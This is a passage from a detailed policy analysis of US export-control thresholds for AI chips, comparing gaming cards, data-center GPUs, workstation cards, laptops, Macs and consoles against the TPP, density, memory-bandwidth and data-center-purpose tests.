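| H100 | Data centers | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |

The RTX 4090 D has a density of 7.7, well above 5.92, and a TPP far above 1,600. It would be in 3A090.a along with the H100 if Nvidia sold it for data centers instead of as a gaming card. The same is true of the RTX 5080, which costs half as much as the RTX 5090 and has a higher density because its smaller die carries less hardware that does no AI arithmetic. Even the $549 RTX 5070 would exceed both thresholds, with a TPP of about 1,900 and a density above 7. The density threshold BIS set does not separate gaming cards from AI chips.

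Nvidia's L20 uses the same AD102 die as the RTX 4090 D, but it is a server card, so all four rows apply to it. To stay below a density of 3.2 on a die of 608.5 square millimeters, it needs a TPP below 1,947. Its TPP is 1,912, about 40 percent of the gaming card's.

SemiAnalysis published the specifications of the H20, L20 and L2 in November 2023, less than a month after BIS announced the rule. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and because it uses the H100's large die, its density is also below 3.2. The L2 uses a smaller gaming die and has a density of more than 5, but its TPP of 1,544 is too low for the table to apply.

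Density limits also have a weakness, because a designer can lower density by using more silicon for the same speed. A data-center chip with the 4090 D's TPP would fall from 3A090.a to 3A090.b if its die grew from 608.5 to just over 795 square millimeters, since 4,707 / 5.92 ≈ 795. To escape 3A090.b, it would need a density under 1.6 and therefore more than 2,940 square millimeters of silicon, over three times the area a lithography scanner can expose at once.

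A designer could reach such an area by putting several dies in one package. BIS partly guarded against this by counting only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised design that chipmakers adopted at around the 16-nanometer generation, so adding very old, cheap silicon would not help. A designer could still add 16-nanometer dies, which cost much less per square millimeter than 5-nanometer ones. I know of no chip that does this, and the package would be large, expensive and slow at arithmetic, but the possibility matters for a cap that relies on density to sort chips.

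BIS made smaller changes after 2023, including corrections published in the Federal Register in April 2024. These set out a second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, for transactions that need no advance notice to the government. The corrections did not change the 4,800 threshold, and the RTX 4090 D remained below it, although some press reports wrongly described the corrections as a ban on the card.

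### Memory bandwidth: the H20 and the cards that followed

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350, so it could write answers faster. For the 16-gigabyte model in the earlier example, the ceiling for a single user is 250 tokens per second on the H20 and 209 on the H100. TPP and density don't reflect this advantage because they measure only arithmetic.

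In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. It expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. The government published its rules for TPP and density but not this letter, so the figures for the exact limits come from press reports.

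Those reports disagreed at first. In May 2025, Reuters cited an estimate by Jefferies, an investment bank, that the limit was 1.7 to 1.8 terabytes per second. Later reports by Reuters and Tom's Hardware gave 1.4. Other accounts of the letters list three limits, any one of which is enough to restrict a chip: 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for links, and 1,700 for the two together. The combined limit would explain the earlier estimate. The H20's NVLink and PCIe links together carry about 1,030 gigabytes per second, which is under the link limit, so its memory put it over.

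Nvidia's later products are the best evidence for the figure of 1,400 gigabytes per second. Its RTX 5090 D, launched in China in January 2025, had the same memory as the RTX 5090, with a 512-bit bus and a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second.

In August 2025 Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090 D with the RTX 5090 D V2, which has a narrower, 384-bit memory bus and therefore a bandwidth of only 1,344 gigabytes per second. Its memory also fell from 32 to 24 gigabytes, because each memory chip needs its own wires on the bus. The core count did not change.

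Both versions of the 5090 D also had to meet the older speed limit, and Nvidia handled this differently from the 4090 D. It left all 21,760 cores of the RTX 5090 active, so games run nearly as fast, and restricted only AI arithmetic. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second for the RTX 5090 and 2,375 for the 5090 D. If the restriction applies evenly across modes, the TPP is:

6,704 × 2,375 / 3,352 ≈ 4,750

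The 5090 D is 1 percent under the performance threshold. Its performance density is 6.3, so it depends on its status as a gaming card, as the 4090 D does.

The RTX Pro 6000D had to meet the same limits with a die that has a TPP of 8,061 in the normal workstation card. According to press reports, it has 84 gigabytes of memory, seven-eighths of the normal card's 96, and its bandwidth is just under the reported limit. Its TPP is less certain. To stay out of 3A090 as a workstation card, it must have a TPP below 4,800, about 60 percent of the normal card's. If it counts as a data-center product, the ceiling for this 750-square-millimeter die is 2,400, or about 30 percent. A cut of either size would help explain why smuggled RTX 5090s could run some models faster than the 6000D.

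Cutting memory bandwidth from 1,792 to 1,344 gigabytes per second lowers the maximum speed for a single user by a quarter but has little other effect. A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits still fits on three cards. A per-card bandwidth limit slightly raises costs for users who can spread a job over more cards, but it doesn't stop them from running it.

BIS also has a published memory threshold, but it applies to memory chips, not processors. Since December 2024, 3A090.c has covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that carries more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the stack. An H100 has five active stacks of roughly 110 square millimeters, each carrying 670 gigabytes per second, or about 6 per square millimeter. The GDDR7 chips on an RTX 5090 each carry 112 gigabytes per second and measure 168 square millimeters, or about 0.7 per square millimeter. The entry does not cover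 GDDR, but such a wide gap, with the threshold falling between the two values, is rare among the numerical tests. If a rule has to separate AI chips from gaming cards by technical specification, the type of memory looks more promising than the speed of the processor, and a test for HBM would have covered the H20.

### Counting transistors at the factory: January 2025

Total processing performance (TPP) is hard to apply at a foundry such as TSMC, which may not know how fast a customer's finished product will be. In January 2025, after dies that TSMC had made for a Chinese customer ended up in Huawei's AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security added due diligence requirements for foundries.

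Under that rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip from roughly the 16-nanometer generation onward is a 3A090.a chip for data centers. There are several ways to overcome the presumption, including if BIS has approved the chip's designer, if the designer qualifies as "authorized", or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry estimates this count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimeter.

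The transistor count is the only one of BIS's measures that an inspector can work out from the wafer, but it barely separates gaming chips from AI chips. Nvidia's AD102 gaming die has 76.3 billion transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion. At the AD102's density of about 125 million transistors per square millimeter, a chip reaches BIS's limit of 30 billion at 240 square millimeters, so even the RTX 5080's die is well over it. Nvidia's gaming chips are allowed because BIS trusts the company as a designer. This is a problem for an EUV cap, because a count made at the factory can clear small chips, but for large ones the inspector has to rely on who the customer is.

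For packages without HBM, BIS scheduled the transistor limit to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, because it expected transistor counts in ordinary chips to keep growing. It has not scheduled similar increases for the TPP or density thresholds.

### The H200 rule: January 2026

President Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 has the same die as the H100 and faster memory, so its TPP is 15,832 and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. BIS carried out the decision in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

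Under the rule, BIS now reviews applications for China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip is below two new thresholds: a TPP of 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is comfortably under both. AMD's MI325X, a rival data-center GPU, is closer to the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Officials appear to have set the thresholds to fit existing chips, whereas in earlier years Nvidia designed chips to meet the limits. Nvidia's best Blackwell data-center GPU, with a TPP of about 40,000, is far above the new TPP threshold.

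The rule changed how BIS treats license applications for much faster chips such as the H200. Those chips still need a license, and the thresholds in 3A090 did not move, so gaming cards under 4,800 TPP remained outside the entry and those above it remained inside. The combination is strange because a Chinese company may now get a licensed H200 with more than three times the TPP of a 4090 D, while Nvidia still has to restrict AI arithmetic on the gaming cards it sells there without a license.

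The conditions on exports matter more than the numerical thresholds. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers for use in the United States. Buyers must screen their own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. Shipments must be tested in the United States before export. Sellers must certify that they are not diverting foundry capacity that would otherwise make chips of a similar or more advanced generation for American users. This last condition resembles the problem that an EUV cap would raise, since it treats leading-edge production as limited, so that one buyer's order leaves less for others.

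### Remote access: November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, that took effect three days later. It deals with Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centers instead of buying them. The rule follows an executive order in calling AI "Super Intelligence", so it calls AI chips "SI semiconductors", but they are still classified under 3A090.

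The rule adds a threshold for whole data centers. Exporters need a license for covered chips if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked sites count together, so splitting the chips between buildings does not avoid the requirement. A later change of use can also trigger it, even if the chips were exported legally. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop.

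Twelve million TPP sounds enormous but is a modest cluster:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 2,271 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 188 |

Adding up capacity fixes one weakness of a per-chip limit, because enough small chips will reach the same total. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the control covers items under 3A090 (except memory) and related entries. On a plain reading, exporting any number of RTX 4090 Ds to such a data center would need no license under this control, because the 4090 D is not a 3A090 chip.

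BIS does not appear to have changed the thresholds or the treatment of consumer chips. Its summary of the rule describes the data-center control, a license requirement for five more countries, tighter conditions for foundries, and the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. Neither this summary nor the list of changes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by Holland & Knight, another law firm, includes a new TPP or density line for single chips. Earlier in the year, Holland & Knight (2026) had reported that BIS guidance from May still treated 3A090.a and 3A090.b as the controlled classes.

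Two of the changes can still affect consumer hardware indirectly. One extends the requirement for advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These items include any gaming card above 4,800 TPP, so an RTX 5090 bound for Singapore is covered unless an exception applies. The other change affects foundries. BIS has removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption that a chip is a 3A090.a chip, and according to Morrison Foerster, the ways that remain depend on where the designer or its parent company is based. For some designers, location therefore matters more and a chip's transistor count is less useful.

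### Chips just under the line

Numerical limits are practical to enforce. An exporter can calculate a card's TPP from its datasheet in a minute and tell whether the card is within the limit without asking anyone. A laboratory can check the figure by running the card, and everyone who does the calculation correctly gets the same answer. The companies that objected to the 2022 rule mostly wanted controls that were easier to apply, and BIS responded by simplifying the calculation.

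The same certainty tells a designer exactly how much to remove. The gaps between Nvidia's China products and the nearest limit are very small.

| Product | Limit it had to stay under | Its value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | TPP 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |
| L20 | Density 3.2 | 3.14 | 1.8% |
| H20 | TPP 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| RTX 4090 D | TPP 4,800 | 4,707 | 1.9% |
| RTX 5090 D | TPP 4,800 | about 4,750 | 1.0% |
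| RTX 5090 D V2 | 1,400 GB/s (reported) | 1,344 | 4.0% |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 1,400 GB/s (reported) | 1,398 | 0.1% |

None of these designs broke a rule, and chips just under the 4,800 limit show that it works as written. The harm depends on how much a buyer can do with such chips and on whether the limit covers the specification that matters for the buyer's task. The H20 is the clearest case of the limits failing, since Nvidia cut its speed by 85 percent and the chip was still very good at inference.

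Fixed thresholds also go out of date. When BIS chose 4,800, the number was just below the TPP of the A100, then two years old. Nvidia's best data-center GPU now has a TPP of 64,000, so a chip at the limit has 7.5 percent of the best chip's TPP, down from 96 percent. Meanwhile, gaming cards have passed the limit. The RTX 3090 of 2020 had a TPP of about 2,280, less than half the limit, and the RTX 5090 of 2025 is 40 percent above it. The current limit will restrict more and more gaming cards, but raising it to exempt them would allow unlicensed exports of chips that BIS once considered too dangerous to export.

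Density has held up better in one respect, because the gap between Nvidia's AI chips and its gaming cards has widened. The H100's density was 2.2 times the RTX 4090's in 2022, and Rubin's, with two dies of up to 858 square millimeters each, is at least four times the RTX 5090's. A threshold of 12 would separate all of Nvidia's current gaming cards from the H100 and its successors. But it would also exempt the RTX Pro 6000 (10.7), the H20 (2.9) and the L40S (9.6), which Nvidia sells for AI servers. It would also encourage chipmakers to design AI chips that score just below 12.

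## The test of whether a chip is designed or marketed for data centers

Under BIS's thresholds alone, even the $549 RTX 5070 would count as a controlled AI chip. It stays outside the controls because when BIS added the density threshold to entry 3A090 in October 2023, it also added a sentence about whether a chip is designed or marketed for data centers. Almost every fast gaming card that Nvidia has since sold in China without a license has depended on that sentence.

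### The wording and its results

In Note 2 to 3A090, BIS exempts any chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. A chip meets the first condition only if its maker neither designed it nor marketed it for data centers, so a chip designed for servers stays controlled even if it is never marketed for them.

BIS said it wanted to keep the new thresholds from covering more and more ordinary chips over time. The note produces these results for a sale to China:

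| Chip | Class | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center chip above the higher thresholds | 3A090.a | A license |
| Data-center chip between the thresholds | 3A090.b | A notice under License Exception NAC |
| Any other chip with a TPP below 4,800 | Outside 3A090 | No license under 3A090 |
| Any other chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | A notice under License Exception NAC |

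The same logic applies to whole computers. One commenter asked BIS to spare civilian products that happen to contain a single controlled chip. BIS refused because this would let companies get around the control by shipping chips inside computers. A desktop PC with an RTX 4090 is therefore a controlled computer, but under Note 3 to the same entry, a PC with an exempt card is not.

To use the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) exception for a sale to China, an exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and the other export control agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the notice. On the 25th day, the exporter either receives a confirmation number for its customs filing or is told that it cannot use the exception. NAC never covers military users or uses, and it does not lift the license requirements that apply to particular blacklisted buyers.

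The notice covers only a card's shipment into China. The owner can then resell the card there without notifying BIS, though the ban on military use still applies.

### How BIS judges design and marketing

Whether a chip is marketed for data centers is easier to check than whether it is designed for them, because anyone can read a product page. BIS did not list the features that make a chip a data-center chip, and it asked the public how to define the exempt chips more specifically.

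The Tom's Hardware article *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* quotes Thea Rozman Kendler, then an assistant secretary at BIS, as saying that an item may count as designed for data centers "based on the technical characteristics of the item", even if its maker does not market it that way. Tom's Hardware took this to mean that a two-slot gaming card with a blower or a fanless heatsink would count as a data-center board whatever its name. That example is not a BIS ruling, but it is a reasonable guess at the kind of evidence an official could use.

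The test may rely on parts that are easy to change. A workshop can replace a cooler after the card has crossed the border, and a manufacturer can choose a bulky one to make a card look like a gaming product. Features that would be hard to fake, such as fast stacked memory or NVLink, are missing from many of the server cards Nvidia sells.

### The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti

Nvidia uses the same mid-sized die, the AD104, in a server card, the L4, and a gaming card, the RTX 4070 Ti. The L4 has a TPP of 1,936, which gives a density of 6.6 when divided by the die's area of 294 square millimeters. As a data-center product, it therefore meets the second condition for 3A090.a (a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92). Exporting it to China requires a license, and License Exception NAC is not available. As a gaming card, the RTX 4070 Ti needs neither a license nor NAC.

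Tom's Hardware gives both cards the same TPP, but its figure looks too low for the gaming card. The RTX 4070 Ti has 7,680 active cores and a boost clock of 2,610 megahertz, compared with 16,384 cores and 2,520 megahertz for the RTX 4090. Scaling down from the RTX 4090 gives:

5,285 × (7,680 / 16,384) × (2,610 / 2,520) ≈ 2,566

The exempt card is about a third faster than the controlled one and 66 percent faster than the L2, the server card that Nvidia made for China with the same die.

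The purpose test reflects a real difference in how useful the two cards are to a data center, though treating them differently looks absurd if the rule is meant to limit arithmetic. The L4 draws 72 watts, fits in a single slot and has 24 gigabytes of memory, while the RTX 4070 Ti draws 285 watts, usually takes up three slots and has 12 gigabytes. The L4 does about three times as much arithmetic per watt, so an operator filling racks would much prefer it. A buyer who has space and cheap electricity loses much less by choosing the gaming card.

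### The RTX 4090's legal status

US restrictions on the RTX 4090 in China are more complicated than the ban that press reports often describe, and for a few weeks in 2023 they confused even specialist reporters.

On October 17, 2023, the day BIS announced the rule, Nvidia (2023) said in a filing that the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090 would need licenses. The rule was to take effect a month later, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that part of it applied immediately. In its next filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs*, Nvidia said the immediate requirement covered only products that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and were "designed or marketed for datacenters". It listed the same products as before, except the L40 and RTX 4090.

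The L40 and the RTX 4090 were missing, probably for different reasons. The L40 was too slow, since Nvidia advertises it at 181 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 2,900. The RTX 4090 was fast enough, but it counted as a consumer product under the data-center test.

In *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban*, Thubron took the omission as good news for Chinese gamers, who were paying up to four times the list price. He also paraphrased the condition as "designed and marketed", which would have made the condition much easier to avoid. But the government had only moved the date forward for data-center chips. The rest of the rule took effect on November 17, and the RTX 4090 became a 3A090.a chip that exporters could ship to China only with a license or after a successful NAC notice. Nvidia stopped supplying it there and launched the slower RTX 4090 D in December.

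### What is known about NAC notices

BIS expected exporters to use the new exception routinely. It estimated that they would submit 3,000 NAC notices a year, at about 19 minutes of paperwork each, and only 200 additional license applications.

The numbers of notices BIS has received and refused for gaming cards do not appear to be public. When a commenter asked for detailed licensing statistics, BIS answered that the law requires it to withhold certain information about applications unless releasing it is in the national interest.

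In February 2024, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the government had not granted the company a license to ship restricted products to China (Fortune, 2024). But NAC is an exception to the license requirement, so a cleared notice would not count as a license, and her statement does not show what happened to any notices.

Nvidia's product decisions are better evidence. It cut down both the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090 to make D versions for China, which it would have had little reason to do if it could rely on shipping the full cards after a 25-day wait. BIS may have objected to the notices, or Nvidia may have expected it to. A company that plans production months ahead may also not want its sales to depend on a review of each new order. In any of these cases, the exception has not let Nvidia freely sell its fastest gaming cards in China. IAPS likewise judged that Chinese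 buyers probably have partial legal access to consumer GPUs, and that BIS has discretion over the exception.

American shops have begun to treat these cards as sensitive goods. Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* reported in October 2026 that a customer in California who bought a PC containing an RTX 5090 had to show identification, state where he would install it and what he would use it for, and sign a form promising not to export it to any country. The export rule is narrower and allows exports to many allied countries without a license. According to Hardwareluxx's *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme*, the law does not require the form, which follows recommendations that BIS made in 2025. The form does not record the card's serial number, so it would be hard to link a smuggled card to the person who signed.

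### Workstation cards

Designers and engineers use workstation cards in desktop computers. These cards are not gaming products or, in most cases, server products, but many of them suit a server rack just as well. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada is two slots wide and has a blower that pushes hot air out of the back of the case, a design that Tom's Hardware thought would reveal a disguised data-center board. Nvidia sells the newer RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell in two workstation versions and a fanless server version, all with the same die.

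The RTX Pro 6000 has a TPP of 8,061, so every version is a 3A090.a chip, whether or not it is designed or marketed for data centers. The test affects only whether the workstation versions qualify for NAC, since the server version clearly does not.

The test matters far more for chips with a TPP below 4,800. In early 2024 Nvidia released the RTX 5880 Ada, a workstation card for China with the AD102 die, 48 gigabytes of memory and a TPP of about 4,400. Its performance density is above 7, so it would need a license if BIS considered it a data-center card. The L20, a server card with the same die and memory capacity, has a TPP of only 1,912. A Chinese company that wanted to run language models could therefore legally get 2.3 times the TPP per card by buying the workstation product.

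Whether a chip is labeled for data centers makes a large difference to the limits it faces, so it matters where BIS draws the line between workstations and data centers. Outsiders still cannot tell which of the two limits Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 6000D to meet.

### Desktop machines for AI

In October 2025, Nvidia began selling the DGX Spark, a $3,999 computer for people who develop AI models that is small enough to hold in one hand. Its GPU has 6,144 cores, the same number as the RTX 5070. Nvidia advertises a quadrillion operations per second, but that figure uses 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip zeros. Without skipping zeros, the figure is 500 trillion, which gives a TPP of 500 × 4 = 2,000.

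The Spark's CPU and GPU share 128 gigabytes of memory, so one machine can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Holding the same model would take three RTX 4090s. The memory is slow, at 273 gigabytes per second, so the model could produce at most about four tokens per second for a single user.

The Spark is clearly not a gaming product, and Nvidia even gave it the DGX name that it uses for its data-center systems. But Nvidia built it for use on a desk, and its TPP is below 4,800, so on a plain reading of Note 2 it is exempt. If it were a data-center product, it would fall under 3A090 unless the total area of its logic dies exceeded 625 square millimeters. The test depends on where a chip is meant to run, so even a chip meant entirely for AI can be exempt.

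The larger DGX Station is also a desktop machine, but Nvidia builds it around a data-center Blackwell GPU. Note 2 applies to the chip, so putting that GPU in a desktop case does not exempt it.

### Arguments over the test

The main argument for the test is that nobody has found a better one. IAPS recommends that BIS keep the distinction between data-center chips and other chips for now, because precise technical definitions are very hard to protect against redesign and IAPS knew of no adequate proposal for one. Nvidia's products that sit 1 or 2 percent below a threshold support this concern about redesign. A company is less sure how an official will judge a card's purpose than whether the card falls below a numerical threshold, which discourages designs that come too close to the limit.

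The test also spares ordinary buyers. Without it, a shop in Vietnam or Saudi Arabia that sold a mid-range gaming card would have been handling controlled goods.

The seller, however, controls most of the evidence. Nvidia writes the product page, picks the cooler and chooses the name. Its driver license forbids running GeForce cards in data centers, which also helps it show that it does not market them for that use. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, argued in 2023 that Nvidia would not try to trick the government because the cost to the company would be immense. He was talking about its server chips for China, but outright mislabeling by a large American company is unlikely here too. Nvidia is much more likely to honestly design a gaming or workstation card that happens to be excellent for AI.

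The more serious objection is that buyers can use a card for something other than its intended purpose. Nvidia cut down the RTX 5090 D V2 to satisfy US rules and meant it for gamers and 3D artists, but Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* reported that AI developers were using it too. According to the Financial Times report that article relied on, Chinese customs put the card on a list of banned goods in May 2026. Beijing wants its AI companies to buy Chinese chips, and it apparently saw the card as more than a gaming product.

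BIS has looked for a technical replacement for this test. In its 2023 rule, it asked for ideas about chips that physically cannot join a large training cluster. Its example was a set of up to 256 accelerators that could exchange data quickly with each other but could communicate with anything outside the set at no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device would prove that it belonged to the set with a cryptographic key stored in tamperproof hardware. BIS would then exempt the product regardless of its speed.

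BIS had servers in mind, but if such a lock limited a gaming card's output, it might not hurt games much, because they send a lot of data to the card and need little back. In the earlier example of six RTX 4090s that split every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model, each card sends 8.7 gigabytes while processing a 2,000-token prompt. At 1 gigabyte per second, this would take almost 9 seconds instead of 0.27. Training across many cards would slow down in the same way. But if the operator gave each card its own group of layers, each would pass on only 16 kilobytes per token, and the lock would hardly matter. The lock would therefore be a reasonable barrier to training but would do little to prevent inference, and someone would still have to show that a determined workshop could not remove it.

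A test based on whether a chip uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be simpler, but it would exempt the L4, the L40S and every version of the RTX Pro 6000, because they all use GDDR memory.

IAPS sees the purpose test as a stopgap and proposes several ways to tighten it. It wants BIS to watch where consumer GPUs go and whether buyers use them for large AI workloads. BIS would refuse license exceptions to blacklisted companies and their close partners, and for any future consumer GPU that is highly suitable for large AI workloads, even if its maker sells it for gaming. Exporters would have to check their customers to use an exception. IAPS also wants manufacturers to make consumer cards more clearly different from data-center cards, and Congress to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to the $223 million that BIS requested for 2025.

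Refusing exceptions is the most direct of these measures, since it would let BIS judge a card by what it can do. But NAC applies only to consumer cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 D, RTX 5090 D and RTX 5880 Ada need no exception, so to cover them BIS would have to lower the limit in Note 2 or restrict particular products directly.

The April 2025 letters that stopped the H20 set a memory limit, which the government seems to have applied to gaming cards below 4,800 TPP regardless of what they were for. If gaming cards had been exempt, Nvidia would have had little reason to narrow the memory bus of the RTX 5090 D a few months later.

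## Phones, laptops and other chips with neural engines

The disputes over thresholds and marketing concern graphics cards, but processors in phones, laptops and game consoles also do AI arithmetic. Most new phone and laptop processors include a neural engine, or neural processing unit (NPU), a block of circuits that does little besides multiply and add the numbers in a neural network. Smartphones had NPUs before Windows PCs did, according to Microsoft's *NPU paves the way toward a more intelligent Windows* (2025). An NPU uses much less power than a GPU for the same arithmetic, so a phone can recognize speech or sharpen a photo without draining its battery.

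### Converting TOPS into TPP

Chipmakers rate NPUs in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. Qualcomm's *What TOPS Means Snapdragon X Series* counts additions and multiplications separately, as the TPP formula in the export rules does. But TPP also multiplies by bit length, and TOPS doesn't. TOPS ratings almost always assume 8-bit numbers, according to fone.tips' *What Does TOPS Mean on an AI PC?* (2026), so a TOPS figure has to be multiplied by eight for comparison with an export threshold.

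Microsoft requires an NPU of at least 40 TOPS in a Copilot+ PC, its label for Windows computers with fast AI hardware. That is 20 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second:

TPP = 2 × 20 × 8 = 320

The laptop's TPP is a fifth of 1,600, the lowest TPP at which the export rules cover even a data-center chip. It is about a sixteenth of the RTX 4090's TPP and a fiftieth of the H100's. Without the conversion to TPP, the laptop would seem to be at a fortieth of the threshold instead of a fifth.

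Phone chips have a slightly lower TPP. Apple rated the neural engine in the A17 Pro, its top phone chip of 2023, at 35 TOPS and gave the same figure for its 2024 phones. If Apple was counting 8-bit operations, the TPP is 280.

The NPU is only part of the processor, and TPP covers the whole chip. Micro Center's *What is TOPS?* lists NPU ratings of 45, 48 and 50 TOPS for the first Copilot+ chips from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD. Intel's 48-TOPS chip reaches 120 TOPS with its GPU and CPU included, for a TPP of 960. For Panther Lake, its next laptop generation, Intel advertises up to 180 TOPS, or a TPP of 1,440. Laptops are getting close to 1,600, but the limit for a chip not designed or marketed for data centers is 4,800.

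Memory restricts these devices more than arithmetic does. In 2024 Apple reported that an iPhone 15 Pro ran a language model of about 3 billion parameters at 30 tokens per second. The model was compressed to an average of 3.5 bits per parameter, or about 1.3 gigabytes. The phone reads its memory at about 51 gigabytes per second, so it could not exceed 39 tokens per second however fast its neural engine was. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 35 gigabytes, more than four times the phone's entire memory. A laptop with 16 gigabytes can hold a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and, at a typical 135 gigabytes per second, generate at most 19 tokens per second.

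### Computers with large unified memory

A gaming PC has separate memory for the CPU and the graphics card, and a model runs fast only if it fits in the card's memory. In Apple's Mac processors, AMD's Ryzen AI Max and the Nvidia chip in the DGX Spark, the CPU and GPU share one pool, called unified memory. Unified memory uses the same kind of chips as laptop memory, which are slower than HBM but let the manufacturer fit much more capacity.

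In August, Apple (2026) announced a Mac Studio desktop with up to 512 gigabytes of unified memory and a memory bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second. Its M5 Ultra processor reads memory faster than an RTX 4090 but slower than an RTX 5090. A 4-bit version of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter V3 model takes about 405 gigabytes, according to the hardware site Hardware Corner. One Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes can hold the whole model, which would otherwise take the memory of 17 RTX 4090s or six H100s.

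V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 37 billion. The computer therefore reads about 22 gigabytes per token instead of 405. Apple's previous top chip, the M3 Ultra, has a bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second, which allows at most 37 tokens per second. Hardware Corner reported more than 20 tokens per second with Apple's own AI software. With other software and an 8,001-token prompt, the same kind of machine took almost 15 minutes to read the prompt and then wrote 6.2 tokens per second. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* gives speeds on an M3 Ultra of up to 17 tokens per second for the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 and up to 3 for the larger Kimi K3.

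These speeds suit a single user who is willing to wait. The M3 Ultra's slow arithmetic causes the long delay before an answer starts. The software developer Willison cites 26 TFLOPS for the M3 Ultra and 100 for the DGX Spark, which has a third of the Mac's memory bandwidth. Apple added matrix-multiplication circuits to the GPU cores of the M5 Ultra, which processed prompts up to four times as fast as the M3 Ultra in Apple's own tests.

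In an independent test, a Mac with the new M5 Ultra chip also finished a set of AI agent tasks in just under half the time of a computer nearly identical to the DGX Spark (Tom's Hardware, *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*). Both ran a 27-billion-parameter model. The Mac cost about $12,000 and the other machine about $10,000.

AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 is a cheaper option with up to 128 gigabytes of memory. AMD advertises 126 TOPS for the whole processor, which gives a TPP of about 1,000. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (2026) compared it with the DGX Spark's chip and Apple's M4 Max, which has about twice the memory bandwidth of the other two. On gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the M4 Max generated text 1.6 times as fast as the AMD chip and 1.5 times as fast as the Nvidia one.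 With a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token, stored at 8 bits per parameter, the AMD chip can generate fewer than four tokens per second.

In its announcement, Apple gives no TOPS rating for the M5 Ultra but claims 4.3 times the peak AI speed of the M3 Ultra. If the M3 Ultra's figure of 26 TFLOPS is for 16-bit numbers, the new GPU reaches about 112 TFLOPS, or a TPP of about 1,800. The neural engine would add several hundred more. The total is probably around half of 4,800, so the export rules would not cover the chip in a desktop, but they could cover it in a server, depending on the area of its silicon.

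Owners can also link these computers. Apple says four linked Mac Studios run AI models up to three times as fast as one, and in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling tested a linked group of M3 Ultras with 1.5 TB of memory in total. The Thunderbolt cables carry at most 15 gigabytes per second in one direction, less than half as much as an RTX 4090's slot, so the group is much better at running a large model than at training one.

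### Game consoles

Sony rates the neural network hardware in its PlayStation 5 Pro, released in 2024, at 300 TOPS for 8-bit numbers. That gives the hardware a TPP of 2,400, nearly half the RTX 4090's. The console has 16 gigabytes of GDDR memory, enough for a 14-billion-parameter model at 8 bits if games and the operating system took up no space.

Owners normally cannot run such a model, because a console starts only software that carries its maker's digital signature. Console makers earn much of their money from games, so they have their own reasons to keep this restriction. Sony once let owners install Linux on the PlayStation 3, and in 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a supercomputer from about 1,700 of the consoles. Sony removed the Linux option that year.

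Hobbyists have broken the locks on several consoles since then, often through flaws that the maker fixed in a later update. The locks also don't cover console chips sold in other products. ASRock sold a cryptocurrency mining board, the BC-250, with an AMD processor that appears to be a cut-down PlayStation 5 die, and hobbyists now run Linux on it. Regulators who exempted consoles would need to track each die until it was installed in one.

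### What billions of small chips could train

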